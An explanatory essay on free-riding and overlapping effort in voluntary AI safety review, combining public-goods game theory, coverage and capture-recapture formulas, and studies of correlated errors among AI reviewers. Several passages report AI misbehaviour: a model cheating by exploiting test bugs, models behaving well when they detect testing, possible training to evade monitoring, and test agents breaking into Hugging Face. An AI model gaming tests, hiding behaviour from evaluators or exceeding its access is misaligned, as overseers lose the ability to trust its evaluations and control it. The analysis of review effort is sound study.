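# Free-riding and effort substitution in voluntary AI safety review

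## Why is safety review a public good, and who supplies it?

AI safety review is the search for dangerous flaws in an AI model, or in the way its developer tests and guards it. The developer does much of this work, alongside paid contractors, non-profit evaluators, government institutes and outside researchers. The law mostly does not require any of them to take part. When one of them finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, everyone who depends on the model is safer, including people who did not help find the flaw. Each party therefore has some reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Their stock example is the lighthouse, which guides ships whether or not they paid for it.

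Suppose a bank and a hospital group run their customer services on the same model, built by another company, and the model has an undiscovered flaw that makes it disclose another person's records when a request is worded in an unusual way. Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it, as Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The bank or the hospital group could pay testers to look for the flaw, and so could the developer, a government institute or a university laboratory. Whoever finds it, the developer can correct the model once and protect both firms' customers.

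That protection is a public good. It is hard to withhold from a firm that did not pay for it, because the correction reaches every customer of the model. One firm's use of it also leaves no less for others. A firm free-rides when it contributes less because it benefits from what others contribute. It can do so innocently, for example by spending its testing budget on another problem that nobody else is looking into.

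To illustrate the incentive, suppose that finding the flaw in time saves each firm 100 and a proper search costs 30, both in thousands of dollars. Each search has an even chance of success, independent of the other firm's, so the miss probability (the chance that a given reviewer fails to find a flaw that is there) is one half. If only the bank searches, each firm expects to save 50, and the bank has 20 left after paying for the search. If both search, the chance that both miss the flaw is one quarter, so each expects to save 75 and has 45 left. The table lists the bank's result first.

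| | Hospital group searches | Hospital group does not search |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank searches** | 45, 45 | 20, 50 |
| **Bank does not search** | 50, 20 | 0, 0 |

The marginal benefit of a search is the benefit that one more search adds. For the bank, it is 50 if the hospital group is idle but only 25 if the hospital group is searching, because a second search helps only in cases the first one missed. A best response is the choice that leaves a party best off given what the others do. The bank's best response is to search if the hospital group is idle (20 versus 0) and to stay idle if the hospital group searches (50 versus 45). The hospital group has the same payoffs.

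In two of the possible outcomes, one firm searches, the other does not, and neither would gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each firm decides at random, searching four times in five, and the flaw is found 64% of the time. If both firms searched, they would have 90 between them instead of 70, but this is not an equilibrium. The second search costs 30 and is worth 50 to the pair, but only 25 to the firm paying for it. If twenty firms used the model, the second search would be worth 500 in total, but still only 25 to the firm paying for it.

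Whether the firms search depends on the cost. If a search costs less than 25, each firm searches whatever the other does. Between 25 and 50, the pattern in the table holds. Above 50, neither firm searches. At a cost of 60, for example, they forgo a search that would bring them 100 in total.

### Where the description is inexact

Safety review usually gives the reviewer more than a share of the common benefit, which is all a contributor gets from a pure public good. Reviewers earn fees, build a reputation and acquire skills they can use on the next model. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about thirty during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In the table, any private reward above 5 for searching would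 make both firms search.

A developer is even less likely to leave review entirely to others, because it sells the model and may have to answer for the harm it causes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company with that much at stake will look for flaws even if others are looking. The theory predicts only that it will look less than it would if it also bore everyone else's losses. Economists call a good with both private and public benefits an impure public good.

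Private rewards do not always favour finding problems. A reviewer that depends on the developer for its next contract may profit more from being agreeable. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, so he is not neutral, but there is reason to worry whenever a developer pays its own reviewer.

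Confidentiality also limits who benefits from a review. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini under an arrangement that hid the questions from Google and the model's internal parameters from the testers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. If Google acts on such a report, Gemini's users gain. But other developers whose models have the same weakness learn nothing from it, and neither does the next reviewer, who may repeat the same work. The evaluation non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is similarly strict about unreleased models. Under the policy in its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames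 when they discuss it. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since developers would share less without it.

The example treats a flaw as something a reviewer either finds or misses, but many reviews end in a measurement that others could reasonably dispute. When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither number robust. A second team that repeated the work and got the same result would have added nothing to coverage, the share of existing flaws that at least one reviewer finds, but it would have shown everyone how far to trust the first team's result.

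### Who reviews frontier models in late 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Almost all outside review of these models is voluntary for the developer. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but there is no penalty if they don't. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that no law requires third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. California went a little further in September, when its governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety and the other creating a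 state registry of AI auditors.

The first reviewer of any model is its developer, which has the staff, the computing power and the unreleased versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three groups of outsiders who supplement the company's internal testing. Some run their own tests of a dangerous capability such as hacking, others check the company's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their own work and report how much it helped.

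Commercial contractors have begun supplying safety review more recently. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay directly for staff of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict of interest. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's own resident assessors.

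Most of the specialist evaluators are small non-profits. Freedman estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining how AI agents behave, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart work with OpenAI on testing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own evaluation of Gemini with a private set of prompts. Academics and civil society groups do the remaining evaluations, usually on the same product that any customer can buy.

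METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

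Safety reviewers that rely on donations can also depend on the AI industry's success. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the funder's next wave of money depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. The funder may therefore have more to give for scrutiny of the industry when the industry does well.

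OpenAI, by contrast, offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. Anthropic now pays its own reviewer, but it has conceded that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which is the textbook way to fund a public good.

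Access varies even more than funding. Reviewers with the least access work from public products and documents, and Brundage and colleagues judge that most third-party assessment is done this way. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that would carry out the deeper audits it recommends, so its case for those audits deserves some caution, but METR's list of its own work shows how much depends on the developer's consent. Of the 22 assessments in METR's *Featured Research*, 19 are labelled "Partnership". The other three, marked as having no company involvement, all concern DeepSeek or Qwen models.

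A partnership can give an outside reviewer a lot of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR use a version without the usual safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning and see written answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it still warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

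Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. The three outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

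### Why a flaw goes unfound

Sometimes reviewers miss a flaw because none of them had the access needed to see it. In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR notes that if later models appear better behaved, training may have taught them to evade the developer's monitoring. METR says a standard test before release cannot settle whether this has happened, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems. Adding more reviewers would not help if they could test only the released product.

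Reviewers may also miss the same problems. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this leaves evaluators guessing at how such a model would behave in ordinary use. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would mislead every reviewer whose tests it can detect, however hard they worked. Reviewers' shared training and habits could have a similar effect. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies' staff during their careers.

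Reviewers may also look less hard because others are looking. This is the problem that the theory of public goods addresses, and from outside it's easy to confuse with overlap, where two reviewers find the same flaw and the second adds nothing to coverage. If testers at the bank and the hospital group use an identical list of trick questions, both searches succeed or fail together, and the chance of finding the flaw is 50% even though both firms have paid. If the hospital group stops searching because the bank is at work, the chance is also 50%. An observer who saw only the success rate could not tell which had happened. But a subsidy that brought the hospital group back to the search would raise the chance to 75% if its methods were independent of the bank's, and would achieve nothing if the two lists were the same.

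It is hard to tell from a description of the field how often reviewers of AI models hold back for this reason. Shortages of time, staff and access would explain many missed flaws even without free-riding. But these shortages also give an evaluator with fifty people a sound reason to skip whatever it believes someone else has covered. When OpenAI prepared its openly downloadable gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible to see how far a malicious user could get. The experiment was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods rather than repeat the work. Their advice changed the final procedure, but only OpenAI ran the experiment, so there was no second experiment to expose anything that both the company and the assessors had overlooked.

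## How much would extra reviewers find if each kept working as hard?

Even if every reviewer worked equally hard, extra reviewers could add less than hoped because some of their findings would overlap. One has to know how large this effect is before blaming free-riding for a disappointing result.

Suppose each reviewer finds any given flaw with probability p, whatever the others find. Then n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the bank and the hospital group, p was 0.5, so two searches gave 75% coverage. The table shows what happens when a single reviewer finds 30% of the flaws, under three assumptions about how hard the flaws are to find.

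| Reviewers | Every flaw has a 30% chance | Half have a 50% chance, half 10% | A fifth are invisible, the rest have a 37.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 49% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 72% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

If all flaws are equally easy to find, a fifth reviewer who works as hard as the first raises the share of flaws found by only 7 percentage points, because the other four have already found 76% of them.

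Coverage is lower when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with each reviewer having a 50% chance of finding any one of them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Five reviewers then find 97% of the easy flaws but only 41% of the hard ones, and they spend much of their time finding the easy ones again. Coverage is higher when reviewers differ in how many flaws they find. If one reviewer finds 50% of all flaws and another independently finds 10%, together they find 55%, compared with 51% for two independent reviewers who each find 30%.

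If a fifth of the flaws are hidden from every reviewer, for example because the evidence is in the developer's internal records, reviewers can never find more than 80% of the flaws.

### The curve in usability testing

In the best-known test of the formula, *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted it to 11 studies of user interfaces for systems such as word processors and telephone banking. In some studies, researchers watched people use the system, and in others, evaluators inspected it for breaches of design principles. The curve fitted every dataset closely, with an R² of at least 0.937. The fitted value of p averaged 0.31 but ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Five people would find 84% of the problems at the average value, 47% at the lowest and 99% at the highest, so the formula is of little use for planning until someone has estimated p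 for the system being reviewed.

Nobody knew how many problems these systems had, so Nielsen and Landauer estimated the total from the same data they used to estimate p. The close fit therefore supports the shape of the curve but can't rule out problems that no tester would ever notice. In a test of an office suite, 15 users ran into 145 problems, 76 of which came up for only one user each, and the model's estimate of the total was 166.

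They also calculated how many evaluators are worth hiring. On a medium-large project where each evaluator costs $600 and each problem found is worth $15,000, the ratio of benefit to cost peaks at about four evaluators. Hiring a sixteenth is still worth the money, because even a small increase in coverage can be worth more than $600.

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) found that evaluators were more likely to notice major usability problems than minor ones. In AI review, serious flaws may be harder to find than minor ones, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

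### Estimating what nobody has found

Overlap wastes effort, but it also helps estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the bank's testers find 30 flaws in the shared model, the hospital group's testers find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The hospital group's testers have found 12 of the bank's 30, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all flaws, the total is 50. The two teams have found 38 different flaws, which would leave 12 that neither has found.

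This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations by tagging one catch and counting the tagged animals in the next. The formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap (30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50). According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), people have also used such methods to estimate the number of faults in large codebases. Estimates from small teams are rough. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, and when Nielsen and Landauer estimated totals from four people's results, the standard deviation was still 21% of the observed total.

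The estimate also assumes that the two teams find flaws independently. If both tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. If they have divided the work, for example with one testing in English and the other in Spanish, there may be no overlap, and the formula can't give a usable estimate.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, proved that even when AI reviewers are not independent, the formula gives a minimum for the number missed, as long as one reviewer's find never makes another's less likely. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers pick out 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Of those 120, each reviewer picked 30 that neither of the others did, each pair picked 6 that the third did not, and all three picked 12. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did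 not pick, the other two each found 30 alone and 6 together, so all three must have missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers. The three reviewers therefore found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. The true share could be far lower, because papers that appeal to no reviewer do not affect the overlap.

To estimate the number missed, somebody has to check a random sample of what the reviewers passed over. In the example, experts who read 192 of the 800 rejected papers could estimate it to within 50, with 95% confidence. This is harder for AI safety because there is no list of possible flaws to sample from. A developer could instead sample a model's conversations, or plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find.

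### Correlated errors

Reviewers' errors are correlated if one reviewer is more likely to miss a flaw when another has missed it. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability q, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Both then miss the flaw with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). If each finds 30% of the flaws, together they find 51% when ρ is 0, about 40% when it is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1. Some correlation arises just because some flaws are harder to find than others (about 0.19 in the table's third column), and shared training and methods can add more.

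Correlated errors are easier to measure in AI models than in people, because researchers can put thousands of identical questions to hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail together, which is what matters for coverage.

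*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that comes closer. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy, and divides by the most that could remain. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, they score (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also accounts for how confident the models are and whether their wrong answers differ. Among 130 models grouped by accuracy, those in the more accurate groups had higher scores with models from other developers. When Goel and colleagues used models as judges, each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it (the average correlation was 0.84), and the preference persisted after they controlled for accuracy. A model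 may therefore be poor at reviewing the mistakes it would make itself.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between frontier models and weaker, openly downloadable ones.

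In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified the logical relation between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. A panel of n judges is equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the panel's judges. That correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

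That formula describes majority votes, but the result is similar for coverage, which requires only one reviewer to be right. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At the panel's average error rate of 32%, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 105 pairs and three would all be wrong on about 34, so the nine models again provided about as much coverage as two or three independent judges. Panels of human annotators were more independent, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 judges by Kohli's estimate. That comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the "correct" answer was whichever one most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake common to most people would not have counted as one.

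### Panels of AI reviewers looking for flaws

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had one model search for flaws rather than answer set questions, reading 110 defective programs eight times. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defects on average. If all defects were equally easy to find, eight readings would have caught about 60%, but they caught 30% because the model kept catching the same ones. Free-riding can't explain any of this shortfall, since every reading used the same instructions and was separate from the other seven, so the model could not slacken in response to them.

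Using other models helped, but it also produced false alarms that somebody has to spend time dismissing. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48% of the defects and wrongly flagged 36% of the correct programs. Forty readings by six families still missed 32 defects. Some of these may not be defects, since two AI raters judged that for 44 of the 57 missed by the first three families, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do.

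Studies disagree about how much different AI reviewers' findings overlap. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. Combining a second model's findings with the first's added false alarms but hardly any new bugs. But in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a large share of the valid comments each came from only one model, and just 11 came from three.

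In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study should also be treated with caution because it has a single author and some of its session records are incomplete.

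Human reviewers seem to make fewer of the same criticisms than AI reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers on 3%, and about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart. Referees write down only some of what they notice, so the 3% probably understates how much the humans saw in common. Still, a mixed panel seems a better choice than a larger panel of similar models.

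### Telling overlap from reduced effort

Low added coverage is therefore weak evidence of free-riding. Suppose a developer plants 100 flaws, and the bank's testers and the hospital group's testers would each find 30 if they worked alone. When they work at the same time, they find 39 between them instead of the 51 the formula predicts. That total could have come about in two quite different ways.

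| | Each team finds | Both teams find | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, correlated finds | 30 | 21 | 39 |
| Reduced effort, independent finds | 22 | 5 | 39 |

The totals are identical, but each team's own count shows whether its effort has fallen. A team still finds 30 if it is working as hard as before, and fewer if it has slackened. An investigator therefore needs every team's full list, including duplicates, drawn up before the team sees anyone else's. Lists of accepted reports aren't enough if reviewers leave out what others have already reported, as they might under a bug bounty that pays only the first finder.

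Even full lists can mislead. Testers in a hurry may find only the obvious flaws, so reduced effort can also increase the overlap. Teams that divide the work will each find fewer flaws in the other's half without doing any less in total. Separating these cases requires a direct record of effort, such as hours, computing time or tests run, for each part of the model. This is easy to collect from AI reviewers. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked figures from company accounts by looking up one line at a time, so the researchers could count its lookups. It made more of them when they told it to expect more errors.

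The most convincing test would randomly vary whether reviewers believe others are reviewing the same model, then compare how hard they work and how many planted flaws they find. If effort falls only among reviewers who believe others are involved, the cause is free-riding or something close to it. Outsiders can rarely get even the simpler records for frontier models, because reports such as AVERI's on Gemini are confidential.

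## When does one reviewer's effort replace another's, and when does it depend on it?

How reviewers' efforts combine partly determines whether one does less when others join. Two testers looking for the same flaw can replace each other, but one firm's checks can't replace another's if their computer systems are connected and an intruder can get in through whichever firm checked its defences less carefully.

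Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, a case now often called total effort. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two others. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. In the best-shot case, the largest does, and the smaller ones add nothing. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so building higher elsewhere adds no protection. Brooks retells and then criticises this example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot case, because one success protects everyone.

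### A model with two parties

The economist Hal Varian applied these cases to computer security. In the model that Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, published in 2004, party i chooses its effort xᵢ to maximise

vᵢ P(F(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢ xᵢ

where vᵢ is what success is worth to that party and cᵢ is the cost of each unit of its effort. F combines the two efforts, and is their sum, the smaller of them or the larger of them. P is the probability of success, which rises with F but by less and less.

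Suppose finding the flaw in the shared model is now worth 10 to the bank and 5 to the hospital group, each unit of effort reduces the payoff of the reviewer who makes it by 1, and P = 1 − e^(−F). A reviewer that puts in effort x then misses the flaw with probability e^(−x). About 0.7 units of effort give an even chance of finding the flaw, and each further 0.7 halves the chance of missing it.

If the bank were alone and had already spent x units of effort, a little more would be worth 10e^(−x) per unit. It would keep searching until that value fell to the cost of 1 per unit, at x = ln 10, or about 2.3 units, when the chance of success is 90%. The hospital group has less to gain, so on its own it would stop at ln 5, or about 1.6 units, with an 80% chance.

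**Total effort.** If the two firms search independently, the chance that both miss the flaw is e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂)), so it depends only on the sum of their efforts. More effort is worthwhile to the hospital group until the total reaches 1.6, and to the bank until it reaches 2.3. In the only equilibrium, the bank therefore supplies all 2.3 units, the hospital group supplies none, and the chance of finding the flaw is 90%. Sharing the 2.3 units isn't an equilibrium, because at that total the hospital group's last unit of effort costs 1 and is worth only 0.5 to it.

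Together the firms value success at 15, so the best total effort for the pair is ln 15, or about 2.7 units, which gives a 93.3% chance of success. The bank stops short of this because it ignores the hospital group's benefit. The free-riding is as extreme as it could be, yet the pair loses very little by it, keeping 11.20 after paying for the search, compared with 11.29 at the optimum. How unevenly reviewers share the work is therefore a poor guide to how much is lost.

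In this model, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does the work, even if another party could do it at a lower cost. If the hospital group could search at 0.6 per unit, its ratio would be 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3, which is still below the bank's 10, so the bank would still do all the searching at a cost of 1 per unit. In AI review, a specialist evaluator may be able to find a flaw at a lower cost than the developer can, but it has less to gain from the repair.

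The prediction that one party does nothing also depends on each unit of effort costing the same. Reviewers have limited staff, so each extra hour probably costs them more than the last. If the cost is half the square of the effort, the bank supplies 1.34 units and the hospital group 0.67. Both then search, but each would still do less if the other did more.

**Weakest link.** Suppose instead that the two firms' systems are connected, each firm can check only its own side, and security depends only on the less thorough check. Neither firm gains by doing more than the other. The hospital group will match the bank's effort up to about 1.6 units (ln 5), and the bank will match the hospital group's up to 2.3. Every pair of equal efforts from 0 to 1.6 is therefore an equilibrium. The best of these gives an 80% chance of success. In the worst, neither firm checks anything, and neither would gain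 by starting alone.

The pair does best when each firm supplies ln 7.5, or about 2 units, which gives an 86.7% chance. This is lower than the 93.3% optimum under total effort because both firms must now add effort for every increase. On its own, the hospital group would stop at 1.6 units, since continuing to 2 would leave it about 0.07 worse off. The bank would gain about 0.26, so it could pay the hospital group to continue.

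Hirshleifer concluded that the supply of a public good comes closer to the optimum under weakest link than under total effort. In this example, the shortfall is larger under weakest link (6.7 percentage points against 3.3), even in the best equilibrium, because the firms value success so differently. If both valued it at 7.5, the best weakest-link equilibrium would be optimal, while under total effort the chance of success would be 86.7% instead of the optimal 93.3%. Hirshleifer's conclusion is therefore most reliable when the parties have similar stakes and avoid the equilibria in which everyone does little.

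In the **best-shot** case, both firms use the same method, so the less thorough search finds nothing the other misses. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with the bank doing all the work. That is one equilibrium, but in another the hospital group searches alone and the chance of success is only 80%.

If the hospital group has already put in 1.6 units of effort, the bank gets an expected benefit of 8 without doing any work. To raise the chance to 90%, the bank would have to do a full search of its own, which would leave it with 9 − 2.3 = 6.7, so it prefers to accept the weaker search. Under total effort, it could have added the missing 0.7 units to the hospital group's 1.6, but here it would first have to repeat everything the hospital group did.

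Each firm does better if the other searches. The bank gets 8 if the hospital group searches and 6.7 if it searches itself, while the hospital group gets 4.5 if the bank searches and 2.4 if it searches itself. If each waits for the other, nobody searches, and if both search, the hospital group's effort is wasted. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, proved for a related model that there is an equilibrium for each party whose effort alone would be good enough to keep all the others from acting. If success were worth only 3 to the hospital group, its search would succeed two times in three, and the bank would slightly prefer to do its own search.

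Cornes and Hartley also showed that a party which expects to do the work may gain by giving money to another party. In their example, two parties have 8 each, and each one's score is what it spends on itself multiplied by the larger of the two contributions. If the first party contributes 4 and the second nothing, their scores are 16 and 32. But if the first party gives the second 4 beforehand, then in the only remaining equilibrium the second contributes 6 and the first nothing, and the scores rise to 24 and 36. A company that would otherwise carry out a review alone may likewise do better to fund another organisation that will then do it.

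### Two meanings of "replace"

Two parties' efforts are technical substitutes if one party's effort can stand in for the other's in producing the result, and technical complements if one party's effort is worth more when the other also contributes. They are strategic substitutes if a party chooses to do less when the other does more, and strategic complements if it chooses to do more. The table shows the bank's best response in the three cases.

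| Hospital group's effort | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 |

Under total effort, the bank cuts its effort by one unit for every unit the hospital group adds. Under weakest link, it matches each added unit until it reaches the most effort it would ever want to make. Under best shot, it keeps its effort the same until the hospital group's search is good enough (at about 1.1 units), then stops searching altogether. A survey of reviewers might therefore show no sign of free-riding under best shot until one of them dropped out.

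In these examples, technical substitutes are also strategic substitutes, but they aren't always. Suppose a flaw appears only after three weeks of testing, no matter who does them, and that finding it is worth 2 to each firm, while a week costs 1. Neither firm will do three weeks by itself. If the hospital group does two, the bank gains by adding the third. The bank then does more because the hospital group has done more, even though a week of testing by either firm counts the same. If the hospital group does all three weeks, the bank again does nothing. UN DESA (2023) lists such thresholds as a separate way for contributions to combine.

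Rivalry can have the same effect. An evaluator that wants credit for finding a flaw may hurry when it learns that a competitor is looking, even though the competitor's discovery would have protected everyone just as well. Overlap between two reviewers' findings is thus evidence that one could have replaced the other, but it doesn't show that either would do less because the other was reviewing.

### Between the extremes

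Few real tasks depend only on the smallest effort or only on the largest. In 1993, Richard Cornes proposed intermediate cases, including one usually called weaker link, in which the lowest effort matters most but the others still count. Cornes and Hartley studied a family of such cases in which two efforts, x₁ and x₂, produce the result (x₁^s + x₂^s)^(1/s), with optional weights on the two terms. When s is 1, the result is the sum of the efforts. As s becomes very negative, the result approaches the smaller effort, and as s becomes very large, it approaches the larger.

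With s = −1 and weights of one half, the result is the harmonic mean, 2x₁x₂ ÷ (x₁ + x₂). Efforts of 1 and 3 produce 1.5. Raising the lower effort to 2 increases the result to 2.4, but raising the higher one to 4 increases it only to 1.6. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) suggested a simpler version that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives the larger ones less weight in the sum.

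Softening the weakest link in this way can make the outcome worse, even though one careless party does less damage. If the harmonic mean replaces the minimum in the bank example, the bank supplies about 1.5 units and the hospital group about 1.05. The chance of success is then 71%, compared with 80% in the best weakest-link equilibrium and an optimum that is still 86.7%. Under a strict weakest link, a firm that reduces its effort below the other's level lowers the result by the full amount of the reduction. With the harmonic mean, the other firm's effort partly compensates, so each firm has more reason to reduce its own.

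Both firms doing nothing is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If the hospital group makes a small effort, the bank's best response is to make one about three and a half times as large. The hospital group then raises its own effort in response, and this continues until they reach the 71% outcome. Under a strict weakest link, the bank would only have matched the small effort.

Cornes and Hartley found a similar loss in a model where each party divides a fixed income between private spending and the public good. Suppose two parties have 12 each and, as before, each party's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the public good. As the rule approaches a strict weakest link, each contributes 4 in equilibrium, though both would be better off if each contributed 6. Economists often assume that parties in a weakest-link game will settle on the best equilibrium because everyone prefers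 it. This result casts doubt on that assumption when the rule only approximates a weakest link.

At the other end of the range, the best-shot results are more robust. When the largest effort matters enough, Cornes and Hartley's model has exactly the same equilibria as the pure best-shot case, even though smaller efforts still count. The problem of who acts can therefore remain even if a second search would find a few things the first one missed.

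### Which case fits which kind of review?

**Repeating one test on one model** is close to a best-shot problem, in which only the largest effort counts. If a government institute has put a model through a fixed list of 1,000 questions, a university that tries 300 of them should find nothing new. Each would rather the other paid for the full test. This fits the review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, where one party ran an expensive experiment and the others commented on its methods.

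AI models' answers vary, so even a repeated test can turn up something new. In Dong's experiment with defective programs, eight readings by one model caught more defects than a single reading, but only about half as many as the coverage formula predicts. Repetition there falls somewhere between best shot and total effort. Repetition is also worth more than best shot implies when people doubt the first result. Outsiders who don't trust a developer's own test gain something from a smaller test by somebody else, even if the developer's test is the most thorough one available.

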